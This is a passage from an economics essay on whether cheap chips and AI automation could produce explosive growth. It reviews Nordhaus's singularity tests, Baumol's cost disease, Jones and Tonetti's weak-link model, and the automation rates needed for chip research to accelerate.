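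Both works estimate a doubling time of about a year, but their agreement is less reassuring because they share an approach and some contributors. Davidson and Hadshar credit Constantin Arnscheidt with helping to suggest the comparison between manufacturers' capital and output, and djbinder builds on earlier work by Arnscheidt and thanks Davidson for comments. The one-year estimates apply only once AI and robots can do all the necessary jobs, so neither work gives a date for the first doubling.

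Both headline figures also assume that owners reinvest all output. A co-author of *The Industrial Explosion* acknowledged in an online discussion that people now reinvest only about 20%. If that continued, a doubling of the number of robots that could take one year would take about five.

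## From abundant chips to growth in everything else

Even if chips multiplied as fast as a closed loop allowed, the rest of the economy might not speed up. Farms, hospitals and building sites need many other inputs, and extra computation may be a poor substitute for them. Chips have already become enormously cheaper, so past growth in the rest of the economy provides a partial test.

The cost of a standard calculation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014, according to *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017). Economic growth did not rise sharply over the same period. Economists measure technical progress by total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital can't explain. In the United States, TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and averaged only 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014.

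### What growth accounting credits to chips

Growth accounting divides an economy's growth among its sources, such as more workers, more machinery and better technology. The economists Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh used it to study information technology, meaning computers, software and communications equipment. Azar (2021) reports in *Moore's Law and Economic Growth* that they credited information technology with most of US TFP growth between 1973 and 2002. Azar also cites Jorgenson's estimates of its share, which were 68% from 1973 to 1989, 88% from 1989 to 1995 and about 66% from 1995 to 2002.

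These shares are large, but overall TFP growth has been slow. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put it at an average of 1.2% a year in American private business since 1950, and two thirds of that would be 0.8 percentage points. Chips could therefore account for most technical progress without making total growth fast. TFP also leaves out the gain from buying more computers, which counts as extra capital in the accounts.

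Azar, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, isolates the contribution of smaller size by asking how much lower productivity would be if electronics were as powerful as today's but as large as in the 1960s. Smaller electronics let manufacturers build machines that were impossible before. For example, a 4,000-pound car can easily hold a half-pound navigation device but not a 5,500-pound supercomputer.

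He took product weights from shipping records and assumed that the weight of semiconductors halves every 18 months. For each year, he counted the combinations of parts that each industry could use without exceeding a weight limit. Then he estimated how much an industry's productivity rises as the number of combinations grows.

By this method, miniaturisation added 0.07–0.12 percentage points a year to TFP growth from 1960 to 2019, or 12–19% of the total. The share rises to 19–30% for 1990 to 2019, when most industries adopted computers. The lower figures leave out benefits that one industry passes on to others. Over all 59 years, the effect adds up to 4–7% higher productivity.

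Some of the assumptions are very strong. If weights halved every 18 months, equipment with the abilities of today's chips would have weighed about 700 billion times as much in 1960. For service industries, Azar sets the weight limit at 30 pounds, which a worker could carry comfortably all day. His estimate also excludes gains from faster chips and larger memories.

Official statistics may miss some of the benefit. At a workshop described in the National Research Council's *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002), the economist David Mowery said there were hardly any measures of quality improvements in industries that use chips, such as cars and consumer electronics. If electronics make a car safer and its price stays the same, the statistics may show no growth.

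Nordhaus looked for such hidden gains. If computers were improving much faster than the statistics showed, the industries that use them would seem to become more productive for no visible reason. He found no broad, unexplained rise in their productivity up to 2014. Poor measurement may well hide some growth, but probably not explosive growth.

### Why a cheap good can stop mattering

The elasticity of substitution measures how readily buyers switch between goods when relative prices change. If chips become 1% cheaper relative to other goods and buyers respond by using 0.5% more chips per unit of other goods, the elasticity is 0.5. An elasticity of zero means that buyers use goods in fixed proportions, as in the chips-and-machines example.

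Suppose chips make up 4% of all spending and become a thousand times cheaper, while incomes and other prices stay the same. With an elasticity of σ, the ratio of spending on chips to spending on everything else changes by a factor of

(1/1,000)^(1 − σ)

If σ is 0.5, buyers use about 32 times as many chips for each unit of other goods, but each chip costs a thousandth as much. Spending on chips relative to other goods therefore falls to about 1/32 of its earlier level, and chips make up only 0.13% of spending. The table compares this case with two higher elasticities.

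| Elasticity | Chips' share of spending afterwards | Real income after the fall in price | Effect of another thousandfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13% | 8% higher | a further 0.3% |
| 1 | 4% | 32% higher | a further 32% |
| 2 | 98% | 41 times as high | a further 977 times |

With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, even free chips would raise real income by only 8.5%, and the first thousandfold fall in price brings nearly all of that gain. With an elasticity of 2, cheap chips replace other goods, so the whole economy's growth comes to match the rate of progress in chips. The disagreement over abundant chips is largely about which elasticity is right.

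Computers have behaved more like the first row since 2000. Jones and Tonetti report that computers' share of income in American private business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%. Computing power grew enormously over the same period.

The evidence from consumer spending is more mixed. Nordhaus studied 89 categories of American consumption from 1929 to 2012 and found that goods whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending. This shift slowed consumption growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. But phones, internet services and other information goods, as a group, gained share in every period while their prices fell. An elasticity below 1 describes computers in business better than it describes digital goods and services in general.

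### Cost disease

In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol described a problem now known as Baumol's cost disease, which arises when some industries improve and others can't. A string quartet takes as many musicians as it did two hundred years ago, while a factory needs less and less labour to make a radio. Concert halls have to pay musicians enough to keep them from taking other jobs, so concerts become more expensive compared with radios. If people keep buying both, the slow industry takes a growing share of their spending and holds back average growth.

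Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea to AI in 2019. They divided production into tasks, some done by machines and others by people, with an elasticity of substitution below 1 between tasks. As machines multiply, their tasks become cheap and take a smaller share of spending. Each newly automated task pushes the machines' share back up. These two effects can roughly cancel out, so a country could automate for decades without much change in how workers and machine owners split income.

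Growth in such an economy depends mainly on how quickly machines take over further tasks, and making them better at the tasks they already do adds less and less. As Jones and Tonetti summarise the work, bottlenecks may limit AI's effect on growth, but growth can be explosive if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

William Nordhaus asked whether data could show a growth explosion coming. To date an economic singularity, he defines it as growth of more than 20% a year. His model has two inputs, labour and information capital, and the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between them.

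If the elasticity is below 1, growth falls back to the pace of the slower input. If it is above 1, information capital takes over production and produces more of itself, so growth keeps accelerating. High substitutability among consumer goods can raise growth only to the rate of the fastest-improving industry.

Nordhaus simulated the second case with an elasticity of 1.25, a constant number of workers and capital that becomes 10% more productive each year. After about 70 years, the growth rate exceeds the range of the chart. By year 80, wages are also rising by 200% a year, although workers' share of total income is approaching zero.

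He then looked for signs of such a process in American data.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What the data showed |
|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | ambiguous; estimates are close to 1 |
| Accelerating productivity | no |
| Rising share of income going to capital | yes, but it would reach 80% only around 2100 |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | no; the ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 |
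| Rising share of information capital in all capital | yes, but more than a century from dominating |
| Unexplained productivity gains outside information technology | no |

The 80% mark matters because growth in his simulation passes 20% a year at about that point. He concluded that the singularity was not near. His second positive result is weaker as evidence about chips because the growth in information capital came especially from intellectual property such as software, while the share of computers and similar equipment had recently fallen.

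Nordhaus published the final version in a journal in 2021. An online discussion of the article, *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*, lists two more tests, on wages and the price of capital goods, which were also negative. More recent figures from Jones and Tonetti allow a rough update of the test on capital's share. In private business, the share rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, or about 0.4 percentage points a year. At that rate it would reach 80% around 2120.

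However, capital grows faster as its share rises in Nordhaus's simulation, so a straight-line projection from the early years gives too late a date. One reader in the online discussion also objected that the tests use a fairly small amount of short-term data and assume a very specific picture of how technology would change. The reader still accepted slow productivity growth as evidence against an early singularity, because periods of stagnation tend to last.

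I think the tests are good evidence that ordinary computing was not about to cause explosive growth. They are weaker evidence about AI, because the elasticity might change once machines can do whole jobs. In Nordhaus's example, cutting an aircraft's crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but cutting it from one to none removes the need for pilots. No one can use data on the first kind of change to predict when the second will come.

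### Jones and Tonetti's weak links

Jones and Tonetti, economists at Stanford, use past automation to estimate the future effect of AI. They call tasks weak links when all of them are essential and hard to substitute for one another, so that the scarcest ones limit output. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. Studies usually find an elasticity below 1 between capital and labour. Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower still, because part of the substitution in those studies comes from firms automating more tasks.

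Their data on output, labour and capital come from US government statistics. The data for private business and agriculture start in 1950, and those for four industries, including computers and software, cover 1987 to 2017. No official statistics show which tasks machines do, so they asked ChatGPT to list at least 100 essential tasks for each sector and judge whether each was automated at different dates. By this count, machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023.

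From these figures they calculate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. People hardly improved at all and, as they point out, a graduate without a computer today is probably not much better at writing essays than one in 1950. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving machines at the tasks already automated, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its later TFP growth.

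These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's judgements. If tasks were automated only half as fast as it estimated, the gap between machines and people would shrink from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement heroic and plan to repeat it many times.

They first calculate how much AI could add to output by doing some tasks infinitely well while everything else stayed the same. With the elasticity they use, perfecting software, which is about 2% of the economy, would raise output by less than 1%. Perfecting thinking work that makes up a third of the economy would raise it by less than a fifth.

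These gains are so small partly because the calculation assumes that people whose work is automated don't move to other work. If they all moved, and did the remaining tasks as well as the people already doing them, the gain from automating a third of the economy would be about 78%. The earlier 1/(1 − X) rule, which allows such moves but no substitution between tasks, gives 50%. But many office workers would need years of training to become electricians or nurses, so the short-run gain could be close to Jones and Tonetti's figure.

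Their main model follows the economy over time and lets workers move. Part of each year's output pays for research, which makes machines better at every task. Firms automate a task when a machine becomes cheaper than a worker. Automation raises output, which pays for more research, so there is a feedback loop. The model has two versions:

| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
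|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Remaining human tasks automated each year | 1.7% | about 4% |
| Growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | nearly 10% a year by 2040 |
| Outcome if people's share of tasks falls towards zero | steady growth of about 19% a year, reached very slowly | infinite income shortly before 2060 |

In the first version, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. Growth would be almost the same for the next 75 years whether machines eventually did every task or people always kept 3% of them. Growth is faster in the second version, but it already starts at 4.2% a year, compared with 2% in the first. The second version assumes that all machines improve like computers, which they haven't done so far.

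### Why the acceleration is slow

If machines do their own tasks so cheaply that only human work limits output, output per worker is proportional to

(1 / share of tasks done by people)^(1/(1 − σ))

With σ at 0.3, the exponent is 1.43, so output grows about 2.7-fold each time people's share of tasks halves. Part of the gain comes from putting twice as many workers on each remaining task. If people's share falls by 1.7% a year, the private-business rate, it halves in about 41 years and output grows by 2.4% a year. If it falls by 4.2% a year, the average rate in the computer industry from 1987 to 2017, it halves in about 16 years.

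Steady automation therefore produces steady growth, however fast chips improve. For growth to reach 20% a year, firms would have to automate 14% of the remaining human tasks every year. In the model, this rate rises slowly as machines improve, because each improvement makes only a few more tasks worth automating.

Whether growth eventually becomes explosive depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ. It resembles the r described earlier: above 1, the feedback is strong enough for growth to explode. They estimate Φ at 0.95 for private business and 2.06 for the computer industry. They also give an approximation:

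Φ ≈ (0.5% + 1.43 × automation rate) / 3%

By this formula, Φ reaches 1 at an automation rate of about 1.75%, and the measured rate is 1.7%. If σ were 0.5 and everything else stayed the same, the 1.43 would become 2 and Φ would be about 1.3. The evidence is therefore too imprecise to show whether Φ is above or below 1 in the private-business version. The finding that acceleration starts slowly is more certain, since a Φ only slightly above 1 would still take many decades to have much effect.

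### When chips can do the scarce tasks

The main reply to the weak-link argument is that AI changes which tasks are scarce. A chip running a spreadsheet does arithmetic, which is already abundant, and leaves the accountant to deal with clients. If a chip running AI could do the accountant's whole job, cheaper chips would directly increase the supply of accounting work, including the client work that had been the weak link.

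Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, develop this reply for the case where AI can do every economically valuable task better than people. The economy could then grow by building more machines, as in Trammell and Korinek's case of full automation. Growiec and Prettner expect output growth to rise towards the growth rate of general-purpose compute, which they put at 20–30% a year.

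They assume that enough energy and other hardware would be available. They mention power grids, cooling and limits to miniaturisation as possible constraints, but expect investment to overcome some of these. For chips, assuming enough energy and hardware leaves out much of the problem, because lithography machines, mirrors and power stations all depend on work that AI can't yet do.

The reply and the weak-link model are compatible. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth becomes explosive if machines eventually do every task, and their slow-growth results come from extending past rates of automation. The disagreement is about whether AI will automate the remaining tasks gradually, as earlier machines did, or many at once.

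### How fast automation has to advance

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues found that growth can be explosive even with bottlenecks, if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. We can use Jones and Tonetti's formula to estimate how fast AI would need to take over tasks in chip research.

Suppose a fixed number of researchers do the tasks that AI can't, and AI labour is abundant in all the others. If AI takes over a share x of the remaining human tasks each year, total research effort grows at a rate of x/(1 − σ). The difficulty of improving chips grows at β times the rate of improvement, g. Progress accelerates if effort grows faster than difficulty, which means

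x > (1 − σ) × β × g

With σ at 0.3, β at 0.2 and chips improving by 35% a year, x has to exceed 4.9%, which means AI would have to take over about one in twenty of the remaining human tasks every year. This automation would replace the 7% yearly growth in the number of researchers that kept Moore's Law going.

| Elasticity between research tasks | Required x if chips improve by 35% a year | Required x if they improve by 70% a year |
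|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0% | 14.0% |
| 0.3 | 4.9% | 9.8% |
| 0.5 | 3.5% | 7.0% |

The required automation rate of 4.9% a year is only slightly higher than the 4.2% that Jones and Tonetti measured in the computer industry, though they measured manufacturing tasks, not research tasks. After ten years at 4.9%, people would still do about 60% of the tasks they did at the start, so chip progress could begin to accelerate long before full automation.

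Sustaining the acceleration is harder, because if chips start improving twice as fast, AI also has to take over new tasks twice as fast. If it reaches tasks it can't do, such as the months-long processing of test wafers in a fab, x falls and the acceleration ends. The calculation also assumes the same elasticity for all research tasks, and nobody has measured that elasticity for chips.

The order of automation therefore matters. If AI quickly took over circuit design but then made no progress on process experiments, chip research would get one large boost. The research could keep accelerating if AI instead took over a few more kinds of work every year, even if it began more slowly.

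### Growth that consumers don't notice

Cost disease seems to require buyers who want a balanced mix of goods. Someone with a thousand phones, for example, would rather have a haircut than another phone. But by the earlier graph argument, a closed set of goods can keep growing without more haircuts if its owners reinvest the output.

Suppose a closed set starts as 1% of the economy and grows by 25% a year, while everything else grows by 2%. After about 23 years it would be as large as everything else, measured at the original prices. Total output would then be growing fast, but if the owners reinvested all of the closed set's output, households' living standards could still be rising by only the usual 2% a year.

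This would not be a growth explosion in the sense most people care about. Nordhaus insists that economists weight each good's growth by its value, and the value of machines depends on what their owners expect to eventually do with them. If nobody has a use for the machines, their price and their weight in total output will fall. A closed set therefore avoids cost disease only as long as someone is willing to invest in it.

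### Telling the two views apart

Both views agree that chips will get cheaper and that AI will take over more work. They differ in what should happen next.

| What to measure | If human tasks keep holding growth back | If AI takes over the scarce tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Computers' share of spending as they get cheaper | falls | rises and stays high |
| Remaining human tasks automated each year | stays close to past rates | keeps rising |
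| Productivity outside information technology | grows at its usual pace | accelerates |
| Labour's share of income | stays steady or rises | falls towards zero |

Labour's share of income is more useful than wages for telling whether machines can do every essential task. Wages rise very fast in Nordhaus's singularity, but they also rise when workers do the last tasks that machines can't. In Jones and Tonetti's model, labour's share eventually goes to zero with full automation and to 100% if people keep some essential tasks.

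Compute's share of spending may be the earliest sign. By the earlier estimate, spending on AI chips is rising about 2.3-fold a year, as we would expect for a good with an elasticity above 1. But much of the money still comes from investors, and computers' share of income also rose in the late 1990s before falling below its old level. A decade-long rise funded by customers would be much stronger evidence.

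Growth figures for the whole economy will probably come too late to help, since even Jones and Tonetti's opposite scenarios look the same for 75 years in the private-business version. Single industries could provide evidence sooner. If AI took over all the work of accountants or pilots, we would see whether the freed money and workers sped up growth in the rest of the economy or whether another shortage held it back.
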